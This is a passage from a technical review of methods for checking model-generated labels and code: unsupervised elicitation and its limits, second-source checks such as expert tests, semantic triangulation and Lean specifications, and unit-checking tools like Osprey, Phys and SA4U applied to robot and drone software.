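| recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| choosing the better chatbot response | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from people) |
| guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People got only about 60% on the last task. For chatbot responses, the answer key was the majority view of four people, so the model's labels beat those of single annotators at predicting a human consensus. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels for its reward. When scored by another Anthropic reward model, it matched, on average, a version trained with professional human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

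The errors in the method's labels did less harm than random errors. Wen and colleagues flipped some correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as the method's labels, and models trained on this set did worse. This is likely because the method's mistakes match what the model would already predict, so training on them changes it little. That also makes the mistakes hard to find by checking the labels against one another.

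*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence can help. A coherent set of labels is one that the original model can describe briefly, so preferring such sets discourages arbitrary patterns. How well this works depends on how closely the model's picture of the world matches reality.

### Coherent labels for the wrong property

Wen and colleagues built a task to show where their method fails. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used the method to label which of two poems was better. The labels matched that person's preferences no more often than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favoured mentions of the sun. Anthropic also notes that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once.

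Later work suggests that the original tasks were fairly easy. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. The examples seem to help by showing the model what the task is. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

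These simpler methods fell behind on larger training sets. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, correct labels added about 10 points of accuracy. The model's own labels mostly added nothing, and in some runs accuracy fell to 50–55%, close to guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test the full method at that size. When they ran the published code on chatbot responses, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples.

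They also found that the contradiction test for misconceptions used the answer key, because it required answers with the same true label to receive the same label from the model. For one question, about the largest European city that isn't a seat of national government, four of the wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The model must label all four true or all four false, so if it recognizes one as wrong, it has to label the other three false too. The 90.9% in the table may therefore be partly due to outside information.

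In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what such labels track when truth isn't the most noticeable pattern. They fed the model's predictions back to it as examples instead of running internal coherence maximization, which takes more compute. They also used methods that read a truth score from the model's internal activity.

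In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two math solutions, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

Another test used political statements whose truth was unrelated to whether they leaned left or right. When the researchers asked for factual accuracy, the labels from nearly every method matched political leaning better than truth. Labels that sort statements by political leaning are perfectly coherent. A third test used online comments with several features, and only the method that feeds predictions back labeled the requested feature instead of the most noticeable one.

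When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, the methods assigned about the same confidence to the opinions as to the mathematics. A developer without an answer key might therefore not notice that the labels describe the wrong property.

A rise in coherence does not reliably indicate better labels. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), the method predicted survey answers for people from different countries. For the three countries with the least accurate predictions, a person supplied four answers to the questions the model was least certain about, and the researchers reran the method with those answers fixed. Accuracy rose substantially, by 33% for Nigeria, while the coherence score fell.

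## Experiments that bring in a second source

The four survey answers helped because a person supplied them and the search could not change them. Other systems get such fixed information from a reference table, an expert, a second model or a run of the program. How much this information helps depends on what it constrains and how much it still relies on the first model's interpretation of the problem.

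### Looking up the units

*AI Buckingham*, the system that compares a model's unit labels with retrieved records, searches data for scaling laws in physics. It needs the right exponents for every quantity, because a wrong exponent changes which combinations count as dimensionless. The labelling has four steps.

1. A model reads a description of the problem and gives each quantity a meaning and a list of exponents.
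2. A search program looks for matching entries among 247 records of physical quantities. It uses the quantity's name, the meaning the model gave it and excerpts from the description, but not the exponents the model proposed.
3. GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, compares the proposed exponents with the records.
4. If it finds a conflict, the first model revises its labels and the check runs again.

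The search leaves out the exponents, so records aren't chosen to match a wrong label. But it does use the model's stated meaning, so if the model misreads a quantity, the search could retrieve the record for the wrong quantity, and the exponents would then agree. In some trials, GPT-5 mini took the symbol η to mean magnetic diffusivity when it stood for electrical resistivity. The records helped correct this, perhaps because the search also used the text of the problem.

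In the experiment, three models each labeled ten physics problems in two wordings, ten times per wording, for a total of 600 trials. A trial succeeded if the quantities and exponents matched a reference answer and the labels passed the review. The middle column of the table already includes the first review, so the difference between the columns comes from one round of revision.

| Model that wrote the labels | Successes before revision | Successes after revision |
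|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 164 of 200 | 194 of 200 |
| GPT-5 mini | 193 of 200 | 197 of 200 |
| all three | 430 of 600 (72%) | 569 of 600 (95%) |

This improvement can't be attributed entirely to the records. GPT-5 mini was both the reviewer and the best labeller, so the two weaker models may have improved because a stronger model reviewed their labels, rather than because of the records. The reviewer could also base a decision on its own reasoning instead of a record. No trial had a model revise its labels without the records, which would have separated the two effects. GPT-5 mini's review of its own labels is the closest case to self-annotation with a reference table added, but it made only seven failed attempts, and revision fixed four of them.

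The benefit of a second source is clear in one problem about air flowing over a surface. One input was the integral of squared speed over a distance, measured in metres cubed per second squared. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini left the extra length out of the units or added a mass, and all 40 of their first attempts failed. After the review, all 40 succeeded. Voting among the first attempts could not have helped, because none was correct.

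The review also raised false alarms. In six trials on rough surfaces, the model's exponents were right from the start, but the trials failed because the reviewer's corrections and the records it cited didn't pass the system's consistency tests.

### Tests written by an expert

A table of quantities can fix the units but not the formula. Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Chain of Unit-Physics*, tried to constrain the formula as well, by having an expert write tests that any correct program must pass. The task was to calculate how long a hot hydrogen mixture takes to ignite. Typical tests require that

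- the mass fractions of all the chemicals add up to 1
- pressure, density and temperature obey the gas law
- temperature and density stay within physical limits
- the amount of nitrogen, which is treated as inert, doesn't change
- energies per kilogram are in joules per kilogram.

Several copies of a model write candidate programs, other agents run them and apply the tests, and the failures go back for another attempt.

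Without the expert's tests, ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two coding agents all failed to produce a correct program, although they could run code and search the web. With the tests, a system built from two smaller open models succeeded in four of five runs, usually after five or six rounds, and ran out of rounds in the fifth. The system's results differed from those of an expert's program by 0.0031% on average.

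This experiment covered one task and used models that are now old. The tests were also not the only difference, since the successful system compared several candidates and got repeated feedback. Sharma and Raman did not run that system without the tests, so the result shows that the combination worked, but not how much of the success was due to the expert.

The failed programs suggest which tests an expert has to think of. Claude Sonnet 4.5's program used enthalpy and the heat capacity at constant pressure, where the problem called for internal energy and the heat capacity at constant volume. Each wrong quantity has the same unit as the right one, so a unit check would pass. The mass fractions could still add up to 1, and the gas law could still hold at the wrong temperature. Catching the mistake takes a further test, such as checking that the total internal energy stays constant. A program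 by Llama 3.3 defined ignition as the moment when the temperature had risen by 100 degrees, which breaks no law of physics but answers a different question from the one asked.

Sharma and Raman accept this consequence, arguing that if code passes every test and is still wrong, the gap is in the expert's tests. An expert's tests can also be too strict. Their published test for the mass fractions allows a deviation of only 10⁻¹⁶, but in ordinary double-precision arithmetic the closest number below 1 is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ away, so a correct program with a single rounding error would fail.

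### Rules written by another model

Experts are scarce, so developers often ask a second model for the tests. Most programs come with unit tests, which each give the expected output for one input. A property-based test states a rule that every output must obey, and the computer generates random inputs to look for a violation. For a sorting function, the rule might be that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. A model writes the rule but doesn't choose each input, so the test can reach cases that no author thought of.

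In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues tested programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 against model-written properties. All the programs had passed the unit tests of two standard benchmarks, but between 2.8% and 15.3% failed a property. On one benchmark, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden set of tests still failed a property.

These figures count programs that a property flagged, and a property can itself be wrong. Holloway and colleagues examined failures by hand and found that 26% exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions, so an answer key written by people can contain errors even though it is an independent annotation.

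The researchers also rotated which models wrote the properties, and concluded that the failure rates weren't caused by models favouring their own code. This suggests that much of the benefit came from general rules and random inputs rather than from having a different model write the properties. The failure rates don't count mistakes that no model's properties caught.

### Solving the problem backwards

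In semantic triangulation, a method from Dai and colleagues, the same model solves both the original task and a transformed version, usually its inverse. Software then checks whether the two solutions are consistent with each other.

Suppose the task is to square a number. The inverse task is to list every number whose square is a given value. For the input 3, a correct program returns 9, and a correct inverse program lists −3 and 3 for 9. The check requires that the list contain the original input, that every number on the list give the same output, and that lists for different outputs have no number in common. If the first program doubles its input by mistake, it returns 6. The inverse program then lists √6 and −√6, and the check fails because 3 is missing. The mistake can pass only if the inverse program contains the matching mistake and halves its input.

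The benefit depends on how often matching mistakes occur. For example, a model might solve a problem correctly 30% of the time, make one mistake 40% of the time, and make three other mistakes 10% of the time each. It might also solve the inverse problem correctly 30% of the time, but make the counterpart of the 40% mistake only 10% of the time and the counterpart of one of the 10% mistakes 40% of the time.

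| Two independent solutions | Both correct | Both wrong in matching ways | Chance of being correct if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the same problem | 9% | 16% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 19% | 32% |
| to the problem and its inverse | 9% | 4% + 4% + 1% + 1% = 10% | 47% |

The rearrangement inequality explains the gain. If you pair the numbers in a list with the same numbers in any order, multiply each pair and add the products, the total is largest when each number is paired with itself. Asking the same question twice pairs the most common mistake with itself, which is the worst case because the two answers are then most likely to agree on a mistake.

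Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable transformation improves on simple agreement under five assumptions.

- The task description has no unintended readings, and only one solution to the task is correct.
- A program's output depends only on its input.
- For every problem there is a different problem that the model can't tell apart from it, in the sense that it writes the same mix of programs for both.
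- A model's various mistakes have different probabilities.
- The transformation changes the chance of a correct solution less than it changes the chances of the mistakes, by a measure the proof defines.

The theorem states that such a transformation exists but doesn't establish that inversion is one. Dai and colleagues chose inversion on intuition because, for example, reading a format takes a different algorithm from writing it. They then tested the choice.

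The researchers ran the method with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 programming-contest problems. A program that agreed with a solution to the transformed problem was on average 24% more likely to be correct than one that agreed with the best alternative, such as a test or specification written by the model. Translating the problem into Chinese or making a trivial change to the task made little difference. Evidently the model repeats its mistakes when a problem is only reworded, but often doesn't when the problem needs a new algorithm. When the researchers dropped part of the check, so that one solution could match several others, the chance of being correct fell by 23% on average.

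The method can also choose an answer the model rarely gives. With GPT-4o, it picked a correct program for eight problems where no answer appeared in half of the samples. On another 31 problems with several valid answers, its choices were correct 14% more often than those made by requiring half of the samples to agree.

In 51% of the method's failures, the model couldn't solve the transformed problem, and in another 15% it had garbled the problem while transforming it, for instance by shortening "the maximum value at any time" to "the maximum value". Another 17% were matching errors of the kind the method is meant to prevent, often because the model's inverse program called its solution to the original problem and so repeated its mistake. The method used about five times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as taking the most common answer.

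### Testing a specification before using it

Model-written specifications did worse in the same experiment. Of those that accepted at least one program, 15% did not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) presents LeetProof, a system that checks for such weaknesses before any code is written. A model writes a Lean specification from an English description, together with about ten examples of inputs and expected outputs. For each example, the system checks that the specification allows the input, allows the expected output, and allows no other output.

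In one task, a program must decide whether a list was sorted and then rotated, like 3, 4, 1, 2. A draft specification required that if the program returns "true", the list has this property. For the list 1, 2, 3 the expected answer is "true", but the system found that the specification also allowed "false", since it restricted only the answer "true". A program that always returns "false" would have satisfied it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" repairs the specification.

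The system finds such outputs by trying random values and small changes to the expected output, such as flipping "true" to "false", adding a little to a number or deleting an item from a list. Like the test in VeriEquivBench, it would raise false alarms on tasks with several correct outputs.

The results depended heavily on who had written the examples. LeetProof wrote specifications for 188 problems from the VERINA benchmark. After a language model reviewed them, seven still departed from the intended meaning, and testing with the model's own examples caught two of these. Three of the five it missed imposed an unrequested limit, such as applying a bound on the input to the output as well. The model's examples all happened to respect the same limits, so the tests passed.

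Feng, Kurin and colleagues then tested the specifications that people had written for VERINA, using the examples supplied with the benchmark. This time testing found 13 of the 16 specifications they eventually judged defective. It also found 18 problems in the 161 tasks of another benchmark, CLEVER.

The comparison, two of seven against 13 of 16, favours outside examples but doesn't isolate their effect. Most of the defective benchmark specifications were too weak, which the third check is designed to detect, while the model's defective specifications that went undetected were too strict. Examples from a different author could have caught the unwanted limits only if they included a case that violated them.

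Testing was fast enough to help people decide which specifications to review. It found the 13 defects in VERINA in nine minutes, while an AI prover that compared the specifications formally took about eight hours. The researchers reported 34 problems in the two benchmarks, which together contain 350 tasks. The benchmarks' maintainers acknowledged 33 of them and were still reviewing the other. Nobody had to reread all 350 specifications to find these problems, but a person who looks only at flagged items will miss any defects the tests don't catch.

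### What each certificate leaves to trust

When LeetProof finishes, it produces a proof that Lean can check. The rules it uses to turn a program into statements that need proof are also proved in Lean, so a user doesn't have to assume they are correct. On 50 programming problems, with a budget of $5 each, it completed the proof for 28. For another 18, it wrote a program but left some statements unproved. Lean has a marker for statements accepted without proof, so a reader can see which ones still need one.

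The system treats tests of the specification as weaker evidence. If a random search finds no counterexample to a statement, the system accepts it provisionally with the same marker and keeps it out of the final proof. A finished proof therefore covers the step from specification to program, but the step from the English request to the specification still depends on about ten examples and a model's review.

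A bare "pass" doesn't show this difference. A more useful certificate would list which parts a machine proved, which it only tested, and who supplied the rest. What is left to trust would differ considerably among the systems described here.

| System | What came from outside the author | What a user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI Buckingham | records of physical quantities | that each quantity was matched with the right record |
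| Chain of Unit-Physics | an expert's tests | that the tests cover the relevant physics |
| Cross-model testing | another model's rules and random inputs | that the rules are correct and complete enough |
| Semantic triangulation | nothing except the results of running the programs | that the two solutions don't contain matching mistakes |
| LeetProof | Lean's proof checker | that the specification means what the user asked for |

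### Whether a second model is independent

The main objection to using a second model is that it has probably learned from much of the same text. The measurements of correlated errors showed that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, and a checker approves any mistake it would have made itself.

Programs that simulate combustion read a file that lists the chemical reactions. Sharma and Raman found that models from different companies tended to choose a file made mainly for methane, although the fuel was hydrogen. Their explanation is that this file appears most often in online documentation alongside words like "ignition". If one of these models had reviewed another's choice, it would probably have approved it. In the run with expert tests, a test failed because of an unsuitable reaction file, and the system corrected the choice in a later round. Claude Sonnet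 4.5 was an exception and picked a suitable file.

A second source can still help a lot when it is only partly independent of the first. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini failed the airflow problem in all 40 first attempts, but GPT-5 mini solved it in 19 of 20, even though all three models come from the same company and share training.

A developer choosing a checker should therefore ask how often it repeats the author's mistakes, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy. If 200 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, a strong checker that resembles the author might accept 98% of the right solutions and half of the wrong ones. A weaker checker with unrelated errors might accept 80% of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. The strong checker would then accept 884 solutions, of which 100 (11.3%) are wrong. The weaker one would accept 650, of which 10 (1.5%) are wrong, but it would discard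 160 right solutions instead of 16.

A model may also have helped produce sources that look fully independent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, retrieved and cross-checked published references to help compile the records that AI Buckingham uses. If Codex introduced an error, GPT-5 mini, which is also from OpenAI, could accept it. But each record lists its sources, so a person can check a disputed entry without asking another model.

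## Unit-checking tools on real code

For two decades, researchers have run unit checkers on programs that people wrote for ordinary use. Most of these programs had no unit labels, so each tool had to get units from another source, such as a person's annotations, variable names, published message formats or a simulator. The results show which errors each source can expose, and which sources would still be independent if a language model wrote the program.

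### Inference without labels

Guo and McCamant tried their tool, which starts with no units, on seven C programs. In the table, variables and constants that must share a unit count as one set. The free choices are the labels that the arithmetic does not determine.

| Program | Lines | Sets | Free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| energy of a launched mass | 46 | 10 | 4 |
| drawing of a tiling pattern | 491 | 29 | 3 |
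| simulation of a quantum wave | 633 | 94 | 34 |
| energy used by a cyclist | 680 | 72 | 29 |
| electrical signals in the head | 1,005 | 102 | 22 |
| properties of stars | 4,974 | 543 | 197 |
| audio compression | 58,413 | 502 | 163 |

In the cycling program, Guo and McCamant began with easy labels such as kilograms and metres per second. After 12 labels, the tool had the correct units for the 48 sets that mattered. For example, it inferred that one variable was in kilogram metres squared per second cubed, which is the watt in base units.

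This was also the program with the swapped comments. It defines two factors for converting speeds to metres per second:

| Name in the program | Value | Converts from, according to the comment | Really converts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mOs_per_miOhr` | 0.44704 | kilometres per hour | miles per hour |
| `mOs_per_kmOhr` | 1000 / 3600 | miles per hour | kilometres per hour |

Guo and McCamant entered the wrong unit for the second factor. The tool accepted it because the program's arithmetic is consistent with either unit, so the only sign of the mistake was that other variables had unexpected units.

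The program contained enough information to reveal the mistake. Both names abbreviate the correct units, and one mile per hour is exactly 0.44704 metres per second. But the tool does not use names and has no data on the length of a mile. The swapped comments, which did not affect the calculations, are the only mistake Guo and McCamant report in the seven programs.

The tool also rejected correct labels. In the audio program, Guo and McCamant tried to label the sampling rate, 44,100, in hertz. The program stores that rate in the same data structure as some times in seconds, and the tool allows only one unit per structure, so it forced the number to be dimensionless. The star program reads many different quantities into a single variable named `d`, which made them all dimensionless too. The cycling and quantum programs had the same problem because some of their functions handle values in several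 units, such as one in the cycling program that reads numbers from the command line. After Guo and McCamant deleted such functions, the tool gave satisfactory results for both programs.

### Labels from developers and documentation

Jiang and Su tested Osprey on seven annotated C programs, four of them from a toolkit for designing mechanical linkages. The programs had about 9,400 lines and 792 unit annotations. Osprey made 51 reports, of which 6 identified real errors, 14 were false alarms and 31 were side effects of other reports.

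Excluding the side effects, 14 of the remaining 20 reports were false alarms, although Jiang and Su describe the tool as precise. Most of the false alarms came from programs that reuse one variable for several units or store different units in one array. Jiang and Su consider these habits bad style, but neither makes the results wrong.

Three of the real errors were previously unknown:

- **A misused formula.** One program divides the length of a link by a unitless number and stores the result as an angle. The error had survived the developers' tests because the result happened to be close to the correct angle.
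- **Arguments in the wrong order.** A function expects an angle, its rate of change, a second angle and that angle's rate of change. The program passes both angles first and then both rates. The developers had tested the code with random values and missed the mistake.
- **A wrong conversion factor.** A function multiplies miles by 1,682 to get metres, but a mile is about 1,609 metres. This function came from the test programs of another unit checker, which had not caught the error.

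C's type checker accepts all three because every value is a decimal number. The second error also shows how a label can be independent of the person who makes a mistake. The input labels are part of the function's definition, so a programmer who misremembers the order of the inputs can't change the labels by writing a faulty call.

Jiang and Su also ran Osprey on Gnuplot and Ghostscript, two open-source programs totaling about 478,000 lines, but only to test its speed. They added no annotations, so a pass would have been almost meaningless.

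CamFort, a tool that Danish and colleagues developed for Fortran, reads unit labels from specially marked comments that other software ignores. A programmer can therefore label an old program gradually without changing how it runs. CamFort can sometimes reveal a problem before anyone adds a label. For example, if a program adds a variable to its own square root, the variable has to be dimensionless, and a scientist who knows that it holds a length will notice the conflict.

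CamFort checks each part of a large program separately and saves a summary of the units at that part's boundaries. In a fluid simulation, this reduced the number of equations that the main part had to import from about 5,000 to 471 and made the check about five times faster.

Danish and colleagues' main case study was the Weather Research and Forecast Model, a program of over half a million lines in about 200 files from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. They took the units from the program's documentation. They report several bugs and undocumented unit conversions in the scientific models they studied.

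Comments in the weather model give some of the units. *Learning units-of-measure from scientific code*, by Danish, Allamanis and colleagues, gives examples that include a temperature commented "in degK" and a pressure commented "in Pa". The comments have no fixed format, so the researchers propose using machine learning to read them along with variable names and familiar constants. Adding 273.15, for instance, usually converts Celsius to kelvin. The researchers were looking for these shortcuts because developers still found labelling a significant burden.

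They expect a person to make the final decision because these clues can be ambiguous. A variable named `TEMP` may hold a temperature, but programmers also use that name for any temporary value. A tool that took its units from the comments in the cycling program would have repeated Guo and McCamant's mistake, which is another reason for caution.

### Variable names as evidence

In *Phys*, Kate, Ore and colleagues treat a variable's name as uncertain evidence about its unit. Their tool, also called Phys, checks C++ programs for the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software that lets the parts of a robot exchange data in standard message formats. The tool works in five steps.

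1. Phys labels every variable that belongs to a standard ROS message, using a table of known units.
2. It compares the other variables' names with 41 common words and abbreviations. "Distance" suggests metres, for example, and "speed" suggests metres per second.
3. It collects clues from the code. If a program adds two variables, they probably have the same unit, and if it takes the cosine of a variable, that variable is probably in radians.
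4. It combines the clues and gives each variable its most probable unit.
5. It looks for conflicts. To limit false alarms, it reports one only if the three most likely sets of units all conflict.

A variable's name is stronger evidence of its unit when more of its letters match an entry in the list. The name `linearSpeedXMps_` matches the five letters of "speed", and the longest entry in the list has 12 letters, so the match score is 5/12, or 0.42. The tool converts this score to a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.71, where 0.5 means no evidence. It then gives the inference from name to unit a weight of only 0.7, compared with 0.95 for the inference that two added variables share a unit.

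In one robot's control program, Phys combined these clues to infer, with a probability of 0.81, that the variable `q1` was in metres per second. The program takes the difference between `q1` and a wheel's rate of rotation, which have different units. As a result, the wheel turns in the right direction, but its speed is off by a factor that depends on its radius. Kate and colleagues note that engineers often respond to such a fault by adjusting the motor controller, which can make the robot unstable.

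On 30 randomly chosen files, Phys assigned units to 783 variables, and the researchers judged about 92% of them correct from their own reading of the code. In the experiment with human annotators, people who relied on names alone were right 51% of the time. The tasks were different, but Phys also used the message table and the surrounding arithmetic.

The next table compares Phys with Phriky, an earlier tool that doesn't use names.

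| Files | Phys: real conflicts | Phys: false alarms | Phriky: real conflicts | Phriky: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 chosen at random | 54 | 2 | 43 | 0 |
| 60 in which Phys had reported a conflict | 156 | 34 | 75 | 3 |

Phys found many more conflicts by using names, but it also raised more false alarms. The second row exaggerates its lead because Kate and colleagues chose those 60 files from the 990 (out of 28,484) in which Phys had reported something.

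The tool made mistakes when programmers used names loosely. Both false alarms in the first row came from `max_velocity`, which one program uses to limit both forward and turning speed. Another program uses `run_vel` for both kinds of speed, and in a third, `width` is a plain scaling factor rather than a length.

A name can also be correct but too vague. A variable called `altitude` could be in metres or centimetres, and Phys deliberately treats these as the same unit.

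A program's author labels a variable by naming it, even if unintentionally. Names can expose a slip, such as a formula that leaves out the wheel's radius. They are less likely to expose a misunderstanding, because an author who mistakes a rotation rate for a speed will probably name the variable as a speed. The same applies to a language model that writes both the formula and the name.

### A table of units for robot messages

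Phys takes its starting units from Phriky, a tool that Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum built around the standard ROS messages and described in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (2017). They read the documentation and made a table of the units of 246 quantities, such as a robot's forward speed in metres per second. This took three to four days, and the same table works for every program that uses those messages.

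Phriky checked 213 open-source robot systems, with 934,124 lines of code in total, and found unit conflicts in 11% of them. It rates a conflict as high-confidence if all the units involved are known and low-confidence if some are unknown.

| Confidence | Reports | Real conflicts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 46 | 40 | 6 (13%) |
| low | 171 | 64 | 107 (63%) |

Many of the low-confidence false alarms involved numbers in the code whose units the table couldn't supply. All six high-confidence false alarms came from cross products and outer products, two ways of multiplying vectors. Multiplying two lengths gives square metres, but the programmers deliberately treated the result as metres.

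One robot's program added metres to square metres in a formula for distance. When Ore and colleagues asked about it, the developers acknowledged the fault and corrected it immediately. Another program added the square of a force to the square of a torque.

A tool that looks only for contradictions within a program could miss the second error. If the program uses the force and the torque nowhere else, they could have the same unit without contradiction. The table fixes the force in newtons and the torque in newton metres, so Phriky could detect the error from a single line.

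### Which mismatches are bugs

A real conflict between units is not necessarily a bug. Ore and colleagues showed eight of Phriky's findings to ten people at six robotics laboratories and asked whether each was a problem. Of the 80 answers, 45 were yes, 27 maybe and 8 no. Seven of the ten considered the sum of force and torque a problem, and the other three said maybe. When a program had merely stored a value in a message field meant for a different unit, eight of the ten said maybe.

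In *Is it a Bug?*, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues examined 180 mismatches that Phys reported in robot code and sorted them into three types. They judged the programmers' intentions from the code, without asking the programmers.

| Type | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| unintentional | storing the change in an angle, `dth`, instead of the turning speed, `vth` | the robot may turn too sharply |
| deliberate but avoidable | using one constant to limit both forward speed and turning speed | changing one limit also changes the other |
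| part of a standard method | subtracting the turning speed from the forward speed to control a wheel | harmless, according to the researchers |

Only a minority were ordinary programming mistakes such as typos. Canelas and colleagues recommend that tools ignore the third type and only warn about the second, because developers stop trusting a tool that reports too many harmless mismatches. Researchers don't always agree on which mismatches are real. Canelas and colleagues count a shared `max_velocity` as one, while Kate and colleagues counted it as a false alarm.

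The wheel example also seems less harmless than its category suggests. The full formula multiplies the turning speed by half the distance between the wheels, which gives metres per second and removes the conflict. The short version gives the right speed only if that half-distance is one metre or another part of the program corrects for it. One person in Ore and colleagues' survey said similarly that a different piece of code would be correct only if a radius equalled one.

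Another standard method sets the turning speed to a constant, called the gain, times the error in the robot's direction. An angle times a plain number is still an angle, so Phys reports a mismatch. Labelling the gain "per second" removes the mismatch, and the label is true because the gain determines how fast the robot corrects each radian of error.

The same kind of edit hid the missing factor of velocity in the energy program, where someone gave the constant 0.5 a unit. The edit is correct for the gain but not for 0.5, and it satisfies the equations in both cases. A developer therefore can't simply forbid a model to put units on constants, because some constants do have units, and someone has to know which ones.

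### Protocol files and simulated flights

In *SA4U*, Taylor, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a tool of the same name to search for unit errors in ArduPilot and PX4, two popular open-source drone-control programs with over a million lines of code combined. The tool needs no annotations from the developers because it gets its units from protocol files and simulated flights.

Both drone programs exchange messages with the pilot's computer in a format called MAVLink, whose protocol files give the unit of each field. The units vary, so a programmer can easily forget a conversion. More than 450 fields are in metres and 35 in centimetres, while more than 100 are in microseconds and 60 in milliseconds.

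The protocol files don't cover the program's other variables, and inference can't always supply the missing information. For example, ArduPilot stores destinations with different frames of reference in one list, so a tool that only reads the code can't tell which frame a particular destination uses. Taylor and colleagues therefore also ran the programs in a flight simulator.

1. SA4U adds instructions to the program that record its long-lived variables, at most once a second.
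2. The program flies a simulated drone, which takes off, visits eight points and lands. Meanwhile, the simulator records 15 values for each simulated object, such as its position and speed, in known units.
3. SA4U compares the two sets of records and looks for variables that match a simulated quantity.
4. It combines the resulting labels with those from the protocol files, and reports an error if no set of units fits both the labels and the code.

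A program variable can match a simulated value in three ways. If it always stays within 5% of that value, SA4U gives it the same unit. If it is proportional to the value, SA4U adjusts the scale, so a variable that is always 100 times the altitude in metres must be in centimetres. The third rule covers predictions such as `target_altitude`, which differs from the drone's altitude for much of the flight but shares its unit because the drone eventually reaches it.

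With the thresholds Taylor and colleagues chose, the third rule produced 8,613 matches, compared with 3,382 for the first and 1,331 for the second. Some matches can be coincidences. For instance, SA4U may label a variable named `emergency_mode_alt` as being in centimetres when it is in metres.

The simulator provides independent evidence of what a variable contains, but not of what the programmer meant it to contain. If the program wrongly stores centimetres in a variable meant for metres, the flight records will show centimetres, and SA4U can detect the error only if another part of the program, or the protocol, requires metres.

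#### Centimetres and metres

SA4U, like Osprey, stores the size of each unit as a base-10 logarithm so that it can distinguish units of the same dimension. The metre is 0, the centimetre is −2 because it is 10⁻² metres, and the yard is about −0.04.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with a previously reported ArduPilot error. The program predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle vertically, but it measures the current gap in centimetres and the speed in metres per second. If the gap is 1,000 centimetres and shrinks by 2 metres per second for 3 seconds, the program subtracts 6 from 1,000, divides by 100 and predicts a gap of 9.94 metres. The correct answer is 4 metres, so the drone may not detect that it will pass too close.

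In SA4U's notation, the gap has a scale of −2 and the product of speed and time has a scale of 0, so the subtraction fails the check. Phys accepts the subtraction because both quantities are lengths.

#### Fourteen new bugs

SA4U found 14 previously unknown bugs, most of which spanned several functions. Taylor and colleagues suggest that programmers usually catch errors within a single function when they try out their code, but easily misunderstand the units that another function or message uses.

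Most of the bugs involved a frame of reference, the starting point and set of directions that a measurement uses. In one, ArduPilot treated the angle to an obstacle as relative to the vehicle. But the message could also give the angle relative to the sensor, in which case the drone might not detect that it was heading for a collision. The unit is the same either way, so checking units alone would not catch the error. SA4U detected it because the protocol includes a field for the frame, which the program never read. After consulting the developers, Taylor and colleagues wrote a fix that discards messages in any frame other than the vehicle's.

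Another bug was that ArduPilot didn't distinguish between two ways a message can give the time, in microseconds since the drone started or since 1 January 1970. The two values have the same unit but different meanings, as in the problem of adding today's temperature to yesterday's. The developers confirmed the bug but hadn't decided how to fix it.

Phys missed all 14 bugs, for two reasons. It doesn't record frames of reference, which were involved in 12 of the bugs according to the paper's table and 13 according to its text. It also ignores scale, which hid two of the bugs, including a satellite positioning driver's failure to convert milliseconds to microseconds.

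Phys failed even though Taylor and colleagues had given it the MAVLink labels, because its own labels have no place for a frame or a scale. However, the comparison favours SA4U, because it uses 14 bugs that SA4U had already found. It doesn't show how many errors Phys might find that SA4U misses.

SA4U also found five of six known bugs from an earlier study. It missed the sixth because it wrongly treated a multiplication as a change of frame. In five randomly chosen files, it made 32 reports, counting duplicates, and 12 of them (38%) were false alarms. Some came from wrong labels based on the simulation, and others from conversion functions that SA4U didn't recognise. With so few reports, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 55%.

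### What the programs' own consistency could not show

The table takes one finding from each tool and shows how a different label would have hidden the error. This shows what each outside source contributed.

| Tool | Finding | Information that exposed it | Label that would have hidden it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and McCamant's tool | swapped comments | the users' expectations about other variables | the wrong label itself, which the tool accepted |
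| Osprey | 1,682 metres in a mile | the length of a mile | a "mile" that is 1,682 metres long |
| CamFort | undocumented conversions | the program's documentation | any unit for the unexplained number that balances the line |
| Phys | wheel speed and rotation rate subtracted | ROS messages and variable names | a rotation rate for the wheel speed |
| Phriky | force and torque added | the ROS definitions of both | the same unit for both |
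| SA4U | obstacle angle in the wrong frame | the frame field in the protocol | an angle with no frame |

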